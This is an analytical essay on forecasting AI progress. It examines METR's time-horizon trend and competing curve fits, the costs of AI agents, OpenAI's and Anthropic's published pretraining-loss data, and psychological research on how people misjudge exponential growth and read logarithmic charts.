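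Ge and colleagues also fitted a version in which both factors grow exponentially. METR's plain exponential is a special case of that version, with γ₂ set to zero, so the richer version should be able to fit at least as well. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-factor models to the success rates on individual tasks and then scored them on the horizons. The errors in their table therefore depend partly on what each curve was fitted to, so the table can't rank an exponential against a sigmoid.

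Models released after their data ended are a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Their single sigmoid passes close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes only two months after the inflection, so its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's later estimates for two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, all of which is above the sigmoid's ceiling.

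The two-factor model did a little better, but its forecast was also too low. Ge and colleagues found that it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then fell behind. Seven-month doublings from GPT-5 give a horizon of roughly 7 hours for that date, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. In the model, the reasoning curve was halfway up by July and most of the rise in the base curve was over, so the horizon had room to about double, to 13 or 14 hours. The reported horizon for late-2026 models is a work week, around three times that. METR measured it with new and longer tasks, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by the new tasks alone.

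Ge and colleagues offered their curve to show that a plateau was plausible on the same data, not as a forecast, and they said that new breakthroughs could sustain exponential growth. This makes their general claim hard to refute, since anyone can describe continued growth as the start of another S-curve. METR's general claim that the horizon doubles at regular intervals is also hard to refute if the interval can change to fit new data. Data can refute only versions of these claims with fixed dates and numbers, and they have refuted the sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025.

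### What a doubling of the horizon means

Whichever curve fits the time horizons, a forecaster also needs to know whether each doubling is an equal step in ability. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from 3 to 30 minutes counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian checked this in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same one for all the AIs, and fitted its shape to the data. They did this with item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate how hard each exam question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the tasks are the questions and the AIs are the students.

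Tasks that take people longer were steadily harder for AI over most of the range, but difficulty barely changed for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. So an AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved far less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on the chart.

They tested their models on tasks held back from the fitting. METR's tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, so they split the families into five groups, fitted the models on four and predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from the GPT-4 period, and some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's original margins of error.

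Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth METR observed. Item response theory gives each AI a single ability score, and they found that these scores, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly but match their own corrected horizons less well. They attribute the close match to the fact that METR's straight line uses each AI's results on all of the tasks, so the small flat region hardly affects the estimate of ability and distorts only its conversion into minutes. METR's chart may therefore show ability well but have the wrong labels in the 2-to-30-minute range.

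These ability scores, like the total scores on METR's tasks, rise by equal amounts when the horizon doubles at regular intervals, so the exponential depends on measuring in human time. Human time is a useful unit because people know what an hour of work is, but it doesn't make the exponential a law about intelligence.

The suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If there were another flat stretch, horizons would shoot up without much gain in ability. A steep stretch could make progress look as if it had stalled. Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. They mention that when METR tried to extend the method to questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to AI success.

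### When the tasks ran out

By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons had taken its contractors eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

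A 50% horizon is easy to estimate when a model passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. When it passes most of the long ones too, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and a small change in slope moves that point a long way. That is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. The human times for the longest tasks were also less reliable, because more of them were estimates.

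On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Several strong models released that spring, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published time horizon. A careless reader could have concluded from the missing measurements that the trend had ended.

Building longer tasks is expensive, and Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon will stay meaningful indefinitely. One person has to debug a single failing test from start to finish, because every step depends on the one before. But a team can split a month-long software project into pieces and work on them at the same time, so in some ways the project resembles a bundle of shorter tasks. (Similarly, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks.) If most long projects can be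 divided like this, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by splitting them up, and the difference between a 200-hour horizon and a 2,000-hour horizon would mean little. Cotra thinks this will probably not work completely, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead.

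METR updated the chart on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they add that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

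The update also tested judgment, which the old suite largely left out because a program had to be able to score every answer. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The horizon on tasks with checkable answers is still doubling, but the models are still behind people on tasks that need judgment.

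Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and mathematics. METR's original suite consisted entirely of such tasks. An exponential trend on that suite is good evidence about checkable work but much weaker evidence about choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. METR expects time horizons to differ by several factors of ten between kinds of work, although its earlier work found similar exponential trends in the other domains it tried.

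### What would separate the curves

More years of data would help, though perhaps less than people hope. In the example of t^6, suppose the measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, a modest error compared with the interval for Opus 4.6. The exponential doesn't exceed the power law by that factor until about t = 9.4, when the power law has grown nearly 15-fold since t = 6. Growth of that size takes about 14 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and more than two years if it is seven months.

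Earlier data can be just as useful. At t = 3 the exponential is 3.2 times the power law, so a few reliable early points would settle the question. These are the hardest points for METR to improve. It did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger suite because the models would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools.

Testing on later data is easier. A forecaster writes down a curve with all its constants, waits, and scores it on models released afterwards. The errors should be measured in logarithms so that the newest and largest horizons don't dominate the score. Extra parameters stop being an advantage, because a curve that overfits the old points will do badly on new ones. Nagy and colleagues ran this kind of test on past data in their hindcasts. METR's time-horizon series is still too short for hindcasts to show much, but every new model adds a point.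 However, METR keeps changing the tasks as models outgrow them, so part of a jump in the horizon may come from the new suite. To measure that part, METR needs to run some of the same models on both suites, as it did in January 2026.

Even so, a curve can pass every test for years and then bend. The best reason to expect a ceiling would be a known cause for one. Pretraining loss has one, the irreducible loss, but nobody has found a comparable limit for the time horizon. Ge and colleagues name two candidates, the cost of scaling base models and the natural maturing of reasoning training. Both could slow progress, but neither implies a particular horizon at which this would happen.

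AI doing AI research could also speed up progress. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026 and published its findings on November 5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI's contribution to the research, and it saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

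That would count against both a ceiling in the near future and a constant doubling time, but it is difficult for outsiders to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster without access to that evidence can see the horizons but not the research process that produces them, or how much of the progress depends on spending that has to keep growing.

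## Does exponential progress depend on exponential spending?

If AI progress is a power law in computing power, and looks exponential only because companies keep multiplying their budgets, then progress should slow when budget growth slows. Companies use computing power to train a model and later to run it for users, which is called inference. METR's chart of time horizons shows neither cost, because it plots the best result a model can reach at any price.

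### What an hour of AI work costs

Over the seven years of METR's chart, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that the cost of reaching the horizons on the chart had therefore probably grown exponentially too, even after large efficiency gains. This would not matter much if costs grew only as fast as horizons, because an agent that does tasks three times as long for three times the money costs the same per hour of human work it replaces. To find out whether costs were growing faster than horizons, Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon.

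To study this, Ord used a log-log chart from METR's page on GPT-5, which plots time horizon against money spent. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far past that point. On the chart, every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. Ord moved a line of this kind until it just touched a model's curve, and the point of contact gave the model's lowest hourly cost. Beyond the point of contact, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon than the one before.

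A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour on this chart. At their cheapest, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour, and xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the longest the models could handle, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. A single o3 attempt at a task of that length costs about $525 and fails half the time, while a human would do the same task for $180.

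Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from spending that cannot continue, and practical use of AI agents would fall further behind the chart over time. He noted that the chart had few models and that some curves jumped at the end because the models gave their answers only at the last moment. He also noted that METR had estimated the prices of GPT-5 and o3, which account for much of the upward trend, from those of the older and expensive o1.

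Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disputed the conclusion. Longer tasks use more computing power, just as longer jobs cost more in wages. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore compares each model's cost with what a human would cost for the same work. If a new model does longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost, the improvement did not come from inference scaling, which means spending more on each unit of work.

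An analysis on Redwood Research's blog, linked in the comments on Redwood's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, uses METR's data to examine the tasks each leading model completed whose length was close to its 50% horizon. The median cost was about 3% of the human cost, and this share did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The analysis also recalculates the horizons counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. Since 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no limit. If heavier spending per unit of work had driven the trend, the tightest limit should have slowed it.

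The two sides disagree because they measure different costs. METR estimates a horizon from results on tasks of all lengths, so a model can raise its 50% horizon to about an hour and a half by completing a few four-hour tasks. The budget per task must then be large enough for those four-hour tasks. Ord divided that budget by the shorter horizon, which makes an hour of work look more expensive than it was. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range, and Ord's method uses the larger figure. Across the models in the Redwood analysis, his method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

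On METR's tasks, the Redwood analysis has the better evidence, though its cost estimates are approximate. They are based on token counts and list prices, assuming that about half of the tokens were input and half output. Models may also succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed attempts raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but did not produce an upward trend. Spending mattered more on other tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher inference prices.

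Even where the best model is expensive, its level of performance may become cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that every model in Ord's chart was among the best when it came out, so the chart shows the cost of being first. Smaller models later match the larger ones at lower cost, partly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a stronger model's outputs.

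### If computing power grew more slowly

A low inference bill does not show that training was cheap. The following calculation is only an illustration of how much the time horizon might depend on training. It uses the estimate that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and assumes that the horizon H is a power law in effective compute E:

H = k·E^b

If the horizon doubles every T years, its yearly growth rate is ln 2 / T, and the exponent b is that rate divided by ln 12. A doubling time of seven months gives b ≈ 0.48, and four months gives b ≈ 0.84. Both doubling times have some support. METR first reported seven months and noted, from only six data points, that progress might have sped up to one doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the figure at about 3.5 months for models from 2025.

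A single power law in compute cannot have both exponents. Either each tenfold increase in effective compute began to lengthen the horizon more, or effective compute began to grow faster than 12-fold a year. If the exponent stayed at 0.48, effective compute would have to grow about 77-fold a year for the horizon to double every four months. Time horizons alone cannot show which change happened.

The same formula shows the effect of a hardware slowdown. The table keeps algorithms improving threefold a year and changes only the growth of computing power. Its last column starts from a horizon of 40 hours (one work week) and ends at 2,000 hours (about one work year).

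| Growth of computing power | Growth of effective compute | Doubling time, with b = 0.48 | Doubling time, with b = 0.84 | From a work week to a work year, with b = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 12 times a year | 7 months | 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 4.5 times a year | 11.6 months | 6.6 months | 3.1 years |
| None | 3 times a year | 15.8 months | 9 months | 4.3 years |

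On these assumptions, progress slows a great deal but stays exponential, even if computing power stops growing. The weakest assumption is probably that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace, since researchers need computing power to test new ideas. If they ran fewer experiments, the bottom row would overstate the pace of progress, though it could understate it if AI systems did much of the research.

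Single training runs have grown less steadily than the fourfold figure suggests. Ord has said, in reply to a critic, that the yearly increase in pretraining compute for leading models fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold. Epoch AI estimates that almost three years after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much training compute as the original GPT-4. OpenAI did train GPT-4.5 with about ten times GPT-4's compute, but was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it.

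Anthropic's runs have been smaller than outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that were the most capable at the time, with less than 10^26 operations each, and many with far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability. Kaplan thought a company might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. He said computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

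The size of the largest training run is a poor guide to what a company spends on progress. Horizons doubled fastest in the years when pretraining runs were no longer growing quickly and companies were moving their spending to other parts of model development.

### The speed-up after 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, using four measures. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The others were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch compared eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one data point and repeated the test. This method penalises complicated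 curves that match past data closely but predict badly.

On three of the four measures, two straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Other curves that bend upward did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate. Epoch plotted the logarithm of the time horizon, so on that measure the two lines represent one exponential followed by a steeper one.

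WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed much of their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of problem. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

The test dates the acceleration but cannot show how much of it came from better methods and how much from bigger budgets. Within a few months, developers began spending more on inference, using more reinforcement learning, and releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning. Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to the increased spending on inference. According to summaries of his essays in the Tremlett and Ord thread, he also argues that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining or inference. If he is right on both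 points, the faster progress depends on unusually fast growth in spending. In the Redwood analysis, however, the cost of agents on METR's tasks did not rise relative to human wages, which weakens the argument for those tasks.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, notes that the ECI trend of OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but became about twice as steep in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the one moving faster took the lead, so the two doublings do not add up to a fourfold speedup at the leading edge of the industry.

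METR thought AI assistance had probably caused much of the roughly twofold speed-up it found at Anthropic, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR cited no decisive evidence. On nostalgebraist's reading, the cause could instead be large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so it is reasonable to ask whether a similar change at Anthropic needs a different cause. But the dates alone do not rule out AI assistance, and both could have contributed.

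### OpenAI's loss data

Pretraining loss lets us examine one input separately, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on November 22, 2026, he proposed using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that sharing the figures would help competitors, but thought the need for common safety measures outweighed this. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

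The slope Cotra and Denain fitted steepens sevenfold, from 0.022 a year before February 2026 to 0.156 a year after it. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Any speed-up is surprising because, under the standard scaling laws, the yearly drop shrinks when effective compute grows at a steady rate.

Most of the drop came from a few recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. The gap between the last two is larger than a typical year's drop before 2026.

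One explanation for the sharp bend in METR's main chart is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have started from this hypothesis. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, OpenAI could have applied two years of ordinary improvements and then used the large stock of chips it had built up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for a bigger run or two, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls the chart "clickbaity" because many readers will see the bend and never reach the discussion.

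The criticism is valid for forecasts that extend the line, because if 2026 was a recovery, neither segment gives the long-run trend. METR's two slopes imply that the loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, about twice the slow rate. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, another year at the steep rate would bring the loss to about 0.61, compared with about 0.71 at the average rate. OpenAI's unreleased model shows that the fast decline had not ended by November, but one more model is not enough to establish how long it will last.

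Better algorithms and data could also lower the loss without a bigger budget. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved performance as much as 12.0 times the computing power would have, and better model designs as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is slower than the threefold yearly gain Epoch AI estimates from algorithms, though Patel and Han tested public methods at a very small scale.

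Patel and Han's result may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so filtering out bad text helps it a lot, while a large one can learn from much more text of mixed quality. Many changes in model design also help mainly by making very large runs possible, which a test on small models would miss. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. If it cannot extend the supply of good text, gains from data could run out, because developers can filter a fixed collection only so much.

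AI assistance is a third possible explanation. By early 2026 coding agents were much stronger than they had been during the flat years, and Patel and Han cite an argument that automated researchers would be good at testing new data collections. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to new training methods, possibly with a burst of breakthroughs in 2027. But a forecast about 2027 is not evidence about February 2026, and the recovery explanation works without AI assistance. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a catch-up ends once the postponed improvements have been made, whereas AI assistance would keep growing as the models improve.

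Finally, the bend could be partly an artefact of measurement. Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also have distorted the measurements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and models from GPT-4o on used another with a larger vocabulary. The newer tokenizer's tokens are longer, so each prediction covers more text and is harder, which raises the average loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its newer models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. That would make progress before 2026 look too flat and exaggerate the ratio between the slopes, but the change came in 2024 and cannot have caused a sharp drop two years later. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

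Ord also objected that the test used only code, on which newer models train more heavily. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and a mix of other material. The results correlated strongly across the three, and his findings changed little whichever he used. This weakens the objection, although he could not test OpenAI's own models.

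A chart of OpenAI's loss against computing power, which Raschka asked for on the day the data came out, would distinguish between some of these explanations. If the 2026 models fell on the same line as the earlier ones, the improvement would have come from more computing power. If they fell well below it, better algorithms or data would be the likelier cause.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break

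On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. The company measures loss on different data from OpenAI's, so the levels are not comparable. The figures that 机器之心 took from the charts are:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
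| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year if the internal model is included. The released models alone show a smaller speed-up, because the best of them, Fable 5.2, got down only to 0.237. Mixing internal and released models also steepens the end of the curve, because the older models appear at their release dates, some time after Anthropic finished training them. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit.

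METR compared the two companies in an update, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises in Swedish. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits the recovery explanation, since a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on.

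If a sudden drop in loss made models much more capable, measures of capability should show a break too. METR reported that neither ECI nor its own METR Capability Index (MCI) shows one in early 2026. Results from individual models show that loss and capability scores can be only loosely related. The scores below, which 机器之心 also reports, come from Anthropic's internal version of ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
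|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, and the three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss. Kaplan attributes these gains, like o3's higher score, to reinforcement learning.

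On December 5, METR's researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the missing break. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example in step-by-step reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely moves. According to Techkoll, they think OpenAI's models have drawn on pretraining and reasoning in different proportions over time. ECI and MCI reflect both, because they let a model use as many output tokens as it needs. Progress could therefore have come mainly from reasoning while the loss was flat, and more from pretraining afterwards, with little change in the total. METR called the explanation possible and published it as a note, which gets less review than its reports.

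If the explanation is right, slower growth in one kind of spending need not slow the total, because developers can put more into another. Ivanov's study gives a rough projection of the possible effect. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Progress with no improvement in loss was therefore about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that capping pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. If time horizons slowed by the same proportion, a four-month doubling time would become about eight months.

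He doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading closed models, particularly under a real cap, which would give companies a strong incentive to push harder on the other methods. Lorica lists this among Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining, along with the time companies would gain to find better ways to train. A cap on loss would also have held back GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable.

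## How well do people read growth curves, and do logarithmic charts help?

Analysts fit formulas to AI trends, but most people who see a chart of AI progress extend the line by eye. Psychologists have tested how well people do this since the 1970s and have repeatedly found that they underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, a tendency called exponential growth bias. A logarithmic vertical axis should help, because it turns an exponential into a straight line, which people extend fairly well. Several teams tested this idea during the Covid-19 pandemic, and their results seem to contradict each other.

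### The first experiments

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the best-known early experiment in 1975. *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) gives an example of the task, in which participants saw the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and estimated the number five places further on. These are powers of e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers. The exponential answer is 22,026, but participants' answers were far lower.

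*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a formula that described the 1975 answers well. If the true series multiplies by e^b at every step, people continue it as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the example b is 1, so with α at 1 and β at 0.2, each step multiplies by 1.22 instead of 2.72, and five steps from 148 lead to about 400. Showing people more points of the series did not improve their answers.

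The 1975 experiment had a serious flaw, which Jones pointed out in 1979. Wagenaar and Sagaria did not tell participants what rule produced the numbers. Many formulas pass through any five points, so without the rule no continuation is more correct than another. A participant who answered 400 had not chosen an exponential, but that is not an arithmetic mistake. Researchers still cite the experiment as the standard demonstration of the bias.

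In 1983 another psychologist, Keren, removed the flaw by stating the rule. In one condition, Canadian participants were told that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation had been 70% a year and would stay at that rate. They then estimated the price 13 years later. The correct answer is about $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70, less than 1% of it. So people underestimate exponential growth even when they know the growth rate, and the general finding of the first experiment holds despite its flaw.

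Keren explained the answers with the formula from the 1970s, in which people apply compound growth correctly but to the wrong numbers, as if the price had started at $5.73 and grown for 2.43 years. Jones found this implausible, since Keren had given participants the right numbers. Jones proposed that people see a series speeding up and extend it as the simplest curve that speeds up, a quadratic, without ever using compound growth. The quadratic that best fits the four prices reaches $55.40 after 13 more years, which is much closer to $20.70 than $2,971 is.

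This example is weaker support than it looks, because a straight line through the last two prices gives $19.12, which is even closer. Jones had better evidence from 1979, when people's answers for series of many sizes were consistently a little below the best-fitting quadratic. Keren also tested people in Israel, who had recently lived through high inflation, and their answers were above the quadratic. Jones argued that the theory predicts this, because people who live through high inflation learn to expect more than a quadratic. The comparison suggests that experience reduces the bias, but the theory is hard to refute if it allows answers both above and below its own curve.

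*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people misperceive exponentials considerably less when they extend a decreasing series than an increasing one, whether they see a list of numbers or a graph. With lists of decreasing numbers, about a quarter of the participants gave the mathematically expected answer.

### Power laws mistaken for exponentials

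A quadratic is close to a power law with an exponent of 2. If Jones was right, people extend exponentials as if they were power laws, whose percentage growth rate keeps falling. That would explain why their errors grow so large over long periods. It would also mean that exponential growth bias is partly a failure to tell the two curves apart.

In *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings*, Ciccione, Lubineau and colleagues (2025) asked 43 kindergarteners and 39 first-graders in Paris to trace a curve on the left half of a page and then continue it on the right half. The children added a bend to a straight line on only 7% of trials. When the curve was quadratic or exponential, kindergarteners drew a curved continuation 56% of the time and first-graders 66% of the time.

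To test whether the children continued quadratics and exponentials differently, the researchers measured where each drawing reached the edge of the sheet, since a steeper curve reaches it sooner. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of curve in either age group, whether the curves rose or fell.

The two correct continuations looked much alike on the page, as the researchers acknowledge, so even perfect drawings would have differed only slightly. Forecasters with a few years of data have the same problem, because t^6 and an exponential can stay within 10% of each other over that time. The children may have been unable to see the difference, rather than unable to understand it. In a second experiment, other children chose a continuation from six options. For a rising exponential, 49% of the five-year-olds chose the correct curve and 42% chose a straight line. For a rising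 quadratic, the correct curve led by 60% to 26%. None of the options continued an exponential as a quadratic, so this experiment did not test whether children mistake one for the other.

Researchers can also mislabel growth curves. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) studied how people use growth curves to make decisions. They drew three curves of an online video's total views, all reaching 10,000 after 20 weeks. They called the curve y = 1.25x^3 "exponentially increasing", y = 500x linear and y = 2,236x^0.5 "saturating". The first and third are both power laws. The cubic's percentage growth rate falls every week, and the square-root curve has no upper limit and would reach 20,000 views in week 80.

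Labelling the cubic curve as exponential made little difference over the weeks that participants had to think about. In a second version of the task, two countries of 10 million people had each vaccinated 2 million after 20 weeks, and participants chose the one that would reach 75% sooner. The cubic reaches 75% in week 31, the straight line in week 75 and the square root in week 281. An exponential with the same value and slope as the cubic at week 20 would reach it in week 29, so the order of the curves and the right answers stay the same. By week 40, however, that exponential would be 2.5 times as high as the cubic. The results are therefore evidence about how people compare curves that speed up with curves that slow down, not about how they read exponentials in particular.

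People found even this comparison hard. In the first experiment, 640 people, most of them students or graduates, each saw one pair of curves. About 62% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 368 who explained their choice by the rate of increase, 95% were right, but only two of the 82 who looked at the beginning or middle of the curve were.

In the second experiment, with 545 people, some participants first had to estimate where each curve would be in week 25. This clearly improved accuracy in the vaccination task, where the share who chose correctly between the straight line and the square root rose from 52% to 84%. The improvement in the video task was smaller and only borderline significant. Reading a value off the existing curve at week 19 did not help significantly in either task. The estimates were often poor. In one group, only 19 of 42 people put the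 cubic in the right quarter of the scale. Forecasting seems to have helped because it drew people's attention to the end of the curve, even if they got the number wrong.

### What a logarithmic axis changes

A semi-log chart spares readers from judging how quickly a curve bends upward, but requires them to read values off a logarithmic axis. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, tested how much harder this makes a graph to understand, using 2,074 people in the United States in April 2020. Half saw total US deaths from Covid-19 on a linear axis and half on a logarithmic one. Participants then said in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more, answered a similar question about an invented disease, and forecast the number of deaths one week later.

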